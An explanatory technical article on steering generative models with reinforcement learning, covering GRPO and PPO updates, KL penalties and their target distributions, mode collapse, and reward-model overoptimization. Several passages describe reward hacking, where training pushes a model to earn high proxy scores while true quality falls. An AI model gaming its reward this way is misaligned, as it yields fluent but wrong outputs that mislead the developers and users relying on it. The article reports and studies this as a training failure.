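# Steering generative models toward complex or unexpected outputs with reward shaping, regularisation and new loss functions

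## How generative models are trained, and what counts as an unexpected output

A generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution over some kind of data, usually text or images, and makes new examples by sampling from it. Developers train the network on a large collection of existing examples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image generation, describes this training as adjusting the network until its distribution is as close as possible to the one behind the data. A model trained this way favours likely outputs. It usually responds to a request for a poem about the sea with the most common kind of sea poem, and to a request for a difficult proof with something that resembles a proof.

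To make good but improbable outputs more probable, developers train the model again with a different objective. They may reward outputs that pass a test, penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, add a reward for variety, or alter the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) so that rare examples count for more. Most improbable outputs are bad, though, and a poorly designed objective makes those more probable as well.

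### Text from tokens, images from noise

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of token. In reinforcement learning, whatever makes such choices is called the policy. For a generative model, this is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt.

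Many image generators work by diffusion. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that this method could produce high-quality pictures. They added random noise to training images in 1,000 small steps until no signal remained, and trained a network to predict the noise in an image at any step. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the steps in reverse. Each step removes a little of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. The broad layout appears first and the fine detail last. Images, like text, are therefore generated through a long series of small random choices, which is why training methods for one often carry over to the other.

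### One round of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to reason, gives real numbers for one round. The software picks 32 questions and the policy writes 16 answers to each, 512 in all. A program then checks the answers. In the simplest scheme, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. (DeepSeek added a reward for laying the answer out properly.)

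Next comes a comparison within each group of 16. Every answer gets an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 such steps, during which its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

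If none of the 16 answers is right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes nothing to learning. This causes much of the difficulty in training on hard problems.

The size of each update also needs a limit, because one batch of samples is a poor guide to a large change. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for this, PPO. It divides the new probability of each action by the old one and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a range, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward and serves as the baseline. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, PPO with that range averaged 0.82, and the same method without a limit averaged −0.39.

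Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipping from Proximal Policy Optimization but drops the value function, typically a network about as large as the policy. Instead, it samples a group of outputs for each question, 64 in the first version, and uses their average reward as the baseline.

The scores can come from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on preferences. People, or another model, pick the better of two outputs, and the network learns to give the preferred one a higher score. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a match with a known answer or a set of tests for a computer program. Yang and colleagues also list the use of a language model to judge outputs directly.

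A reward model can score a poem, which a simple check cannot do, but it is also easier to exploit. DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks because its researchers had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It is possible because the score is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality people care about, which is called the true reward. A check of the final answer is also a proxy, because it passes a correct number even when the argument behind it is bad.

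### KL divergence, entropy and pass@k

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, has moved from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence between two distributions, P and Q, is zero when they are the same. In this kind of training, P is normally the policy and Q the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the model before training began. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.74 bits. This asymmetry is one reason Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that KL "distance" is only a colloquial name.

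Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so the software estimates the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model by sampling outputs from the policy and averaging log P − log Q, where P is the policy's probability for an output and Q is the reference model's. This divergence is large when the policy gives a lot of probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. A KL penalty subtracts β times the divergence from the reward. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact formula, which reweights the reference model's probabilities according to the reward.

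Entropy, −Σ P(x) log P(x), measures how spread out the policy's choices are. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits, and a policy that always gives the same answer has zero. Low entropy is fine when a question has one right answer. Mode collapse is when the policy produces only one or a few kinds of output even though many would be good.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Drawing exactly k samples and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so they drew n = 200 per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

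pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 samples are correct, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.94 (more precisely, 0.948).

The measure distinguishes what a model can produce from what it usually produces, and the best settings for each can differ. Raising the sampling temperature flattens the token probabilities. For one smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

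### Surprise, novelty and complexity

The usual measure of how unexpected an output is, relative to a given model, is its surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprise = −log₂ p

An output with probability one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and an output with probability 1 in 1,000 carries about 10. The surprise of a sequence is the sum of the surprise of its tokens. Twenty tokens with probability one half each carry 20 bits in total, roughly one chance in a million, even though no single token is unlikely. Any particular long text is therefore very improbable, so comparisons make sense only per token or between outputs of similar length.

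If a policy always produces one particular output, its KL divergence from the reference model equals the surprise of that output under the reference model. The divergence is therefore about 10 bits if the reference model produces that output 1 time in 1,000, and about 20 bits if it does so 1 time in a million.

As a goal in itself, surprise is useless. Someone who types 100 characters at random from the 26 letters and the space bar produces one string out of 27 to the power of 100, which comes to about 475 bits, and no model can get that figure lower on average for strings of this sort. A model that gives each correct next character of ordinary prose an even chance spends 100 bits on the same length. Random characters thus beat every poem ever written, and training that maximised surprise alone would arrive at gibberish long before it arrived at anything original. (A program that always picked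 the least likely token would score higher still and be no better to read.)

A similar problem arises with images. Ho and colleagues calculated how many bits their model would need to store an image exactly, which is a measure of surprise, and found that most of those bits described detail too fine to see.

Creativity is usually defined as novelty together with usefulness. This is a better target than surprise alone, although novelty and usefulness are both hard to measure. Novelty is difference from some set of other outputs, which may be the model's other answers to the same prompt, its training data, or everything people have made so far. It differs from surprise because an improbable output can still be a copy. For example, a word-for-word copy of an obscure poem may be extremely improbable as a reply to "write a poem", but it is not new. Usefulness depends on the task. A proof has to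 be valid, and a picture has to show what the prompt describes.

Other outputs are hard to reach because they are complex: they require many right steps before any reward arrives. A language model's reward is typically zero at every token until the last. If a solution takes 50 steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9 and cannot repair a mistake, it succeeds about 0.5% of the time. The full sequence of right steps is rare even though each step carries only 0.15 bits of surprise.

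In three example problems from Chen and colleagues, Codex wrote a correct function with probability 0.9 when asked to add 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 when asked to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 when asked to undo a cyclic shuffle of the characters in a string. With groups of 16 samples, the second problem would yield at least one success in about 95% of rounds. The third would yield one in about 8%, and in the other rounds GRPO would have no success to compare with the failures.

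### The reward, the regulariser and the loss

The reward is one of three places where developers can change this training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the accuracy check did not penalise. So for the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, but performance fell slightly.

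A second is the regulariser, a term that limits how far the policy drifts or how narrow it becomes, regardless of how the outputs score. It is usually a KL penalty, though Schulman and colleagues also offered an entropy bonus as an option in PPO. The weight on the KL penalty, β, varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* to 0.001, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with software tools, omits the KL term.

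The loss determines how much each example or step counts in training. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights their theory gave for different noise levels, so heavily noised images counted for relatively more. On a standard set of small photographs, their FID score, which measures the gap between generated and real images, improved from 13.51 to 3.17. The model's fit to the data, measured by likelihood, got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value.

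Reward shaping, regularisation and new loss functions overlap. For example, the standard approach with PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token, while *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty in the loss to keep the advantage simple to compute.

### Degenerate and unreliable outputs

Pushing a model too hard by any of these methods makes its outputs worse in one of two ways, which call for different remedies. Lambert lists signs of over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. They include repeated text, switches of language and too many special characters. Such outputs are degenerate, meaning that they are broken as text regardless of their score. The equivalent in images is artefacts.

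The same list includes mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to an extremely wrong answer. Such a text is well formed but unreliable. Unreliable outputs include fluent but false answers, inconsistent answers (the same question gets a different answer on the next draw) and overconfident answers (those given with 95% confidence are right 60% of the time).

Readers can easily spot degenerate text, and a simple repetition counter catches some of it, but catching a fluent error requires already having the right answer. A KL penalty is probably also less effective against fluent errors, since the reference model assigns very low probability to gibberish but may assign fairly high probability to a plausible mistake.

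Pass@k can hide unreliability because it counts a problem as solved even if 99 of 100 answers were wrong. That is reasonable when a checker can pick out the correct answer. Chen and colleagues also tested selection without a checker, using a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. One sample per problem solved 37.7% of the problems, and a perfect checker choosing among 100 samples would have solved 77.5%. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 percentage points out of a possible 40.

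## What a reward with a KL penalty asks the model to become

For the most common training objectives, a formula gives the target distribution, which is the distribution the policy would reach under perfect optimisation. If a good but rare output has a low probability in the target, neither longer training nor a better optimiser will make it common.

A prompt with only three possible outputs is enough to show this. Outputs A and B are equally good and each earn a reward of 1, while output C is poor and earns 0. The reference model produces A with probability 0.60, B with probability only 0.01, and C with probability 0.39. Real prompts have far more possible outputs, but the arithmetic is the same.

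### Reward alone

Without a penalty, training maximises the expected reward:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y)

Here π(y) is the policy's probability for output y, and R(y) is that output's reward. The sum is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest reward. If a single output has the highest reward, the average reaches that value only when all the weight is on that output, so the best policy gives the same answer every time. If B's reward were 1.001 instead of 1, the best policy would always produce B, even though A's reward is 99.9% as large.

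When A and B tie, always giving A, always giving B and any mixture of the two all score exactly 1. The objective therefore does not favour keeping both, and the outcome depends on the path that training takes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which outcomes that are already frequent get more of the learning signal. In the example, the average first update raises the network's raw score for A 60 times as much as its raw score for B, because the policy samples A 60 times as often.

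Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". They argue that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it, because the optimum would still be to repeat the single best output. They add that a full distribution is useful even for a translator or summariser, which may need only one good answer, because it lets developers measure how uncertain the model is and because the single most likely output is often a poor one.

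### The penalty and its target

Written out in full, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The logarithms are natural ones from here on. Both sums run over the same outputs with the same weights, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in square brackets do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

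π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero. This happens when π equals π*, so π* is the target distribution. Each output's target probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

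At β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², or 7.39, for A and B, and 1 for C. The target probabilities are 0.905 for A, 0.015 for B and 0.080 for C. At β = 0.1, the multiplier for A and B rises to about 22,000, and the target probabilities are 0.984 for A, 0.016 for B and almost 0 for C.

With β = 0.5, the target distribution scores 0.794 on the penalised objective. The untrained reference model scores 0.61, and a policy that always gives A scores 0.745. A policy that always gives B receives the full reward, but its penalty is so large that it scores −1.30, far below the untrained model. The penalty therefore prevents total collapse onto A, but it also gives a policy that specialises in B a very low score.

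### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief given evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of a good output are 0.61 to 0.39, or about 1.6 to 1. At β = 0.5 the evidence multiplies these odds by 7.39, which gives about 11.6 to 1. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000. Lowering β therefore turns the reward from weak evidence into nearly conclusive evidence.

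Training then amounts to variational inference, a search for the closest available approximation to a posterior that nobody can compute directly, because for a language model the normalising constant Z is a sum over every possible text. This view is useful in practice because it distinguishes specifying the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. A better optimiser helps only with the second problem.

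It also connects training to methods that don't change the model's weights. The simplest is filtering, in which software discards any unacceptable output from the reference model and draws again. Filtering out C gives A 98.4% of the time and B 1.6%, which is the distribution the KL target approaches as β goes to zero. When a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, perfect training with a weak penalty would therefore produce the reference model with its mistakes removed. This is useful because the user no longer needs a checker or repeated draws, but the correct answers keep the same relative proportions.

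Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that this kind of training works because it matches a distribution rather than maximising reward. Reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term, while some methods that minimise a divergence without using reinforcement learning work about as well as those that use it. But they call their account preliminary. It does not explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and it gives little help in choosing β.

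### Small reward differences and equal rewards

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping the variety of the original model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, started from the same target and reached a much less comfortable conclusion. They compared the target probabilities of two outputs, which removes Z:

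log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

When the reference model assigns two outputs the same probability, the ratio of their target probabilities is exp(difference in reward / β). *DeepSeek-R1* uses β = 0.001, so a reward difference of 0.1 gives a ratio of e¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁴³. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the same difference gives a ratio of about 12.

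This matters most when the scores come from a reward model, because two equally good poems will rarely get identical scores. If one scores 0.1 higher by accident, a policy that reached its target at β = 0.001 would practically never produce the other. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β, so β is only meaningful relative to the scale of the rewards. GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of their group, which is at most 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1, so it at least doubles the differences between them.

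The other result concerns outputs with equal rewards, which is the normal case with verifiable rewards. The reward term is then zero, so their probability ratio is the same in the target as in the reference model. A is 60 times as likely as B before training and remains so in the target at every value of β. Lowering the penalty takes probability away from C and divides it between A and B in the same ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that poor exploration is not the cause. The objective gives a policy no incentive to favour B over A, however often it has sampled B.

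To overtake a common output, a rare one needs extra reward greater than β times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. β is therefore the extra reward needed for each unit of extra surprise. If B's reward rises to 1.2 while A's stays at 1, and A is 60 times more likely under the reference model, B overtakes A when β falls below 0.2/log(60) = 0.2/4.09, or about 0.049. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this relation in a small simulation with two high-reward regions, where the rewards were 0.75 and 1.0 and the better region was about seven times less likely under the reference model. The formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

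The range in which both outputs get a reasonable share is narrow. With B at 1.2, each has at least 10% of the probability only while β lies between about 0.032 and 0.105. Above that range B is scarce, and below it A is. A developer would have to find such a range for every prompt, and each prompt has its own rewards and its own reference probabilities. (GX-Chen and colleagues use the same relation to design a reward that gives all good outputs equal probability.)

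An entropy bonus changes this arithmetic somewhat. GX-Chen and colleagues also derived the target for an objective with both a KL penalty of strength β and an entropy bonus of strength η:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp( R(y) / (β+η) )

The exponent on the reference probability is below 1, which flattens the reference model. If β and η are both 0.1 and A and B both earn 1, the ratio between them falls from 60 to √60 ≈ 7.7, and B's share rises from 1.6% to 11%. But the flattening also applies to bad outputs. With the entropy bonus alone, at η = 0.1, a good output is only 22,000 times as likely as a bad one, and a language model can produce far more than 22,000 meaningless strings for every good poem.

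### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is asymmetric, so two penalties are possible. The usual one is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), and the other is the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). Many descriptions call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", where a mode is a region of high probability. The standard example fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps. Reverse KL is large when the curve puts probability where the distribution has very little, so minimising it places the curve over one hump. Forward KL is large when the curve puts very little probability where the distribution has a hump, so minimising it stretches the curve across both. This example does not show that a forward KL penalty would keep a language model diverse.

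GX-Chen and colleagues explain why this does not follow. The bell curve must choose between the humps only because it cannot have two of its own. A flexible model can match both, and then either divergence reaches zero at the same distribution. The picture is also about the distance between the model and its target, whereas the penalty measures the distance between the model and its reference. Replacing one penalty with the other changes the target itself, which for forward KL becomes

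π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is the constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues also proved that, for rewards in general, following the gradient of this objective is not the same as minimising a forward KL to any fixed target.

With A and B both earning 1, the two penalties give these targets for the example:

| Output | Reference model | Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | Forward KL, β = 0.5 | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 |
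|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, common) | 0.600 | 0.905 | 0.842 | 0.984 | 0.948 |
| B (good, rare) | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| C (poor) | 0.390 | 0.080 | 0.144 | 0.00003 | 0.037 |

The ratio between A and B is 60 in every column. The forward penalty spreads probability more widely than the reverse one, but the extra probability goes to C. This may partly explain why *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better in experiments on mathematics with a small Qwen model. The paper itself suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful for mathematical reasoning.

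When rewards differ, a forward KL penalty only slows the concentration of probability on the best strategy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on models that settle on a single solution strategy, proves that the best strategy gets at least 1 − ε of the probability once the reward gap divided by β reaches (1 − that strategy's reference probability)/ε. If B earns 1.2, the bound guarantees B at least 95% of the probability when β is about 0.01 or less. With reverse KL, B passes 95% once β falls to about 0.028.

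The usual labels can also mislead about forgetting. In Lambert's account, reinforcement learning can preserve old skills better than supervised training does, even though supervised training, which imitates fixed examples, minimises a forward KL and might be expected to preserve more. He explains that fitting the new examples draws probability away from what the model knew, while reinforcement learning can shift the region the model samples from and leave the rest alone.

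The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), describes the regulariser's role more carefully than the 2025 version. The 2025 version attributed coverage of the modes mainly to the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, rather than to the type of KL. The 2026 abstract says that the regulariser determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises, so its role is "more nuanced" than generic mode-seeking or mode-covering. The abstract limits the claim of collapse to "common settings", namely weak penalties and equal verifiable rewards. This claim is narrower than the title suggests, and the example supports it.

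Other researchers still blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises the reverse KL to its target, which concentrates the model on some of the target's high-probability regions and leaves others out. *Beyond Mode Collapse* similarly holds that training reinforces the first successful answer found and ends the search for others. Both claims are consistent with the formula, because they concern the policy's divergence from the target before training reaches it. A policy that perfectly fit the target in the example would still leave B at 1.6%, whichever divergence was used to train it. A different divergence might keep B from vanishing during training, but making B common would require changing the target.

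### The loss of diversity in practice

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early and careful measurement of the loss. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model against a reward model. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model to summarise Reddit posts by imitating about 120,000 examples. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries, and used it to train the summariser further with PPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. The reference model was the summariser before PPO.

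To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. One metric counted distinct sequences of one to five words, corrected for length. Another used a separate network to compare the summaries' meanings, and a third measured contradictions between summaries. The PPO model was much less diverse than the supervised one on the first two metrics, but the third showed no meaningful difference.

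They repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of models, in five sizes. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the word-sequence score was 0.79 after supervised training and 0.07 after reinforcement learning, and the score for differences in meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Sixteen summaries of one post had become nearly the same summary. Summaries of different posts remained about as varied as before, with 0.87 on word sequences and 0.73 on meaning for both versions of that model. (In LLaMA and some smaller OPT models, diversity across posts did fall a little.)

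GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the PPO model's summaries to the supervised model's for both Reddit posts and news articles, but the PPO model's summaries were less diverse. Kirk and colleagues saw no clear loss of diversity in models trained to follow general instructions. However, they suspected that their metrics, which suit short texts, were unreliable here, so this result is weak evidence for or against a loss.

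They also varied β from 0.01 to 1.0, and the models with stronger penalties were less diverse and generally worse at summarising. This does not fit the theory, under which a stronger penalty should move the target back toward the supervised model, which was far more diverse. The most likely explanation is that these runs ended far from their targets, although they did not test this.

GX-Chen and colleagues cite later studies, from 2024 and 2025, that report similar losses of variety in answer formats, random choices, creative tasks and reasoning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that training with verifiable rewards often improves pass@1 while making pass@k worse. The target distribution alone cannot explain this pattern. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target gives correct answers at least as much probability as the reference model did on every problem, so both measures should rise or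 stay level. If pass@k falls, either training has missed its target or the policy has generalised poorly to problems outside the training set. The loss of diversity therefore seems to have at least two causes. The objective favours outputs that were already common, and training loses further variety on the way to the optimum.

### When the penalty preserves diversity

A KL penalty can counter the second of these causes, the loss of variety during training. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, represented planning as finding a route through a network of 100 points joined by one-way links, a setting simple enough for proofs. They trained a very small language model, with a single layer, first on example routes and then with a basic form of reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 for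 an invalid one.

One of their theorems covers training without a KL penalty, after the model has stopped making invalid moves. In expectation, each further update leaves the model's choices either as far from an even spread over the valid moves as they were, or farther. Every valid route earns the same reward, so an update reinforces whichever one the model happened to sample, and nothing restores the routes it missed. In the experiment, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems and continued to narrow until it produced one route per problem. Its accuracy on new problems then declined. (GRPO would behave differently at that point, because all advantages are zero when every answer in a group is correct. It could still lose routes earlier, while some answers are wrong.)

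Adding a KL penalty changes the end point. Wang and colleagues proved that each possible next move then has either zero probability or a probability proportional to

π_ref(move) × exp( p(move) / β )

where p(move) is the chance that a route through that move turns out valid. This is the target distribution again, applied to single steps, with the chance of success as the reward. A move that drifts below its share now has something to pull it back. In the experiments, the models with a penalty still produced many different routes at the end of training, but they were less accurate on the training problems, and a stronger penalty increased both effects.

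Wang and colleagues add the condition that the reference model must already be reasonably capable. If it gives a valid move very little probability, the penalty keeps that probability from vanishing but also from growing much. They suggest this explains why some studies find the penalty helpful and others find that it holds learning back.

Some claims for the penalty are weaker than they sound. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL and entropy penalties "prevent mode collapse", in the sense that every output with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. But at β = 0.001, the share that C keeps is below 10⁻⁴³⁴. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* is closer to practice in describing the penalty as a force that opposes collapse and needs careful tuning.

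In this example, the penalty would be enough if the reference model gave A and B 0.305 each instead of 0.60 and 0.01. If both earned 1, the target at β = 0.1 would be an even split with almost nothing left for C, preserving the diversity a developer would want. The penalty would fail if the reward model happened to score B at 1.1 and the developer set β to 0.001, because A would then almost disappear. With the original reference probabilities and equal rewards, the penalty keeps B's share at about 1.6% instead of losing B altogether. But B would appear in only about a fifth of groups of 16 samples, and no setting of β would make it more common relative to A.

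## How far a model can be moved before true quality falls

The three-output example assumed that the reward was right to rate A and B as good and C as poor. A trained reward model makes mistakes, and it tends to make more of them on outputs unlike its training data. A policy produces more of these outputs as it moves away from the reference model, so its scores become less reliable as they rise. Researchers therefore often set a limit on KL divergence, and several have tried to measure how large it can get before the true reward falls.

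### The rise and fall of true reward

Human judgement at every stage of many training runs would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons and optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies. They could then measure the gold score of the language models' answers at any point.

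They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.)

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell as the optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

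best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β′d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β′ log d)

Here α and β′ are fitted constants, and β′ is unrelated to the KL penalty strength β. Larger proxy models had a smaller β′, so their curves peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula only because it fit best among several candidates, and it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

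The second curve peaks at d = exp(α/β′ − 1). With invented constants α = 1 and β′ = 0.25, this is e³, or about 20, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 400 nats and a gain of 5.0. The gain is 4.3 at half that distance, 3.1 at twice that distance, and zero at d = e⁴, or about 55. Stopping too early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late. The peak is also sensitive to the constants. Lowering β′ to 0.20 would move it to d = 55, where the gain is zero at β′ = 0.25.

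With a better proxy, a model can be moved further before true quality falls. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and beyond that more data helped all of them. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for the 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion one, so the larger policy did not decline sooner. It gained less because it started from a better position.

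Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run early would, which casts doubt on the usual view of the penalty as a safeguard. At a given distance, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

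How much KL divergence is possible before true quality falls also depends on the method. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar gains, so 10 nats under PPO is not comparable with 10 nats under best-of-n. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behaviour a great deal.

The fall in the gold score could be explained by proxy errors other than random noise, such as errors that grow as the policy reaches less familiar outputs. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing outputs with higher proxy scores would still raise the true reward on average, only by less than the proxy score. If the noise and the true reward had equal variances, the true reward would rise by half as much as the proxy score on average.

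### Preference training without a reward model

Some methods train the policy on preferences directly, and they show the same pattern. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), turns the formula for the target distribution around. If the policy is the target for some reward, that reward must equal β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is then

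−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use a squared loss and a hinge loss. Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts at seven strengths of KL penalty (β), and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with weak penalties usually peaked within the first quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

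The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data are stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than they are for the logarithm in the formula. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was a good indicator of the win rate, so a developer who tracked only those two measures would miss the decline.

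Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall in quality by noting that the loss compares only the answers in the dataset, while a language model can produce vastly more. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the data contain one preference for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. Any policy that gives those two answers equal probability minimises the loss, even if it gives nearly all its probability to the third, which nobody judged. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to unseen sequences.

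### Setting the budget from the amount of data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly

gain ≈ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(pM) } )

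Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p describes how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The gain grows with the square root of the budget or of the logarithm of the data, whichever is smaller.

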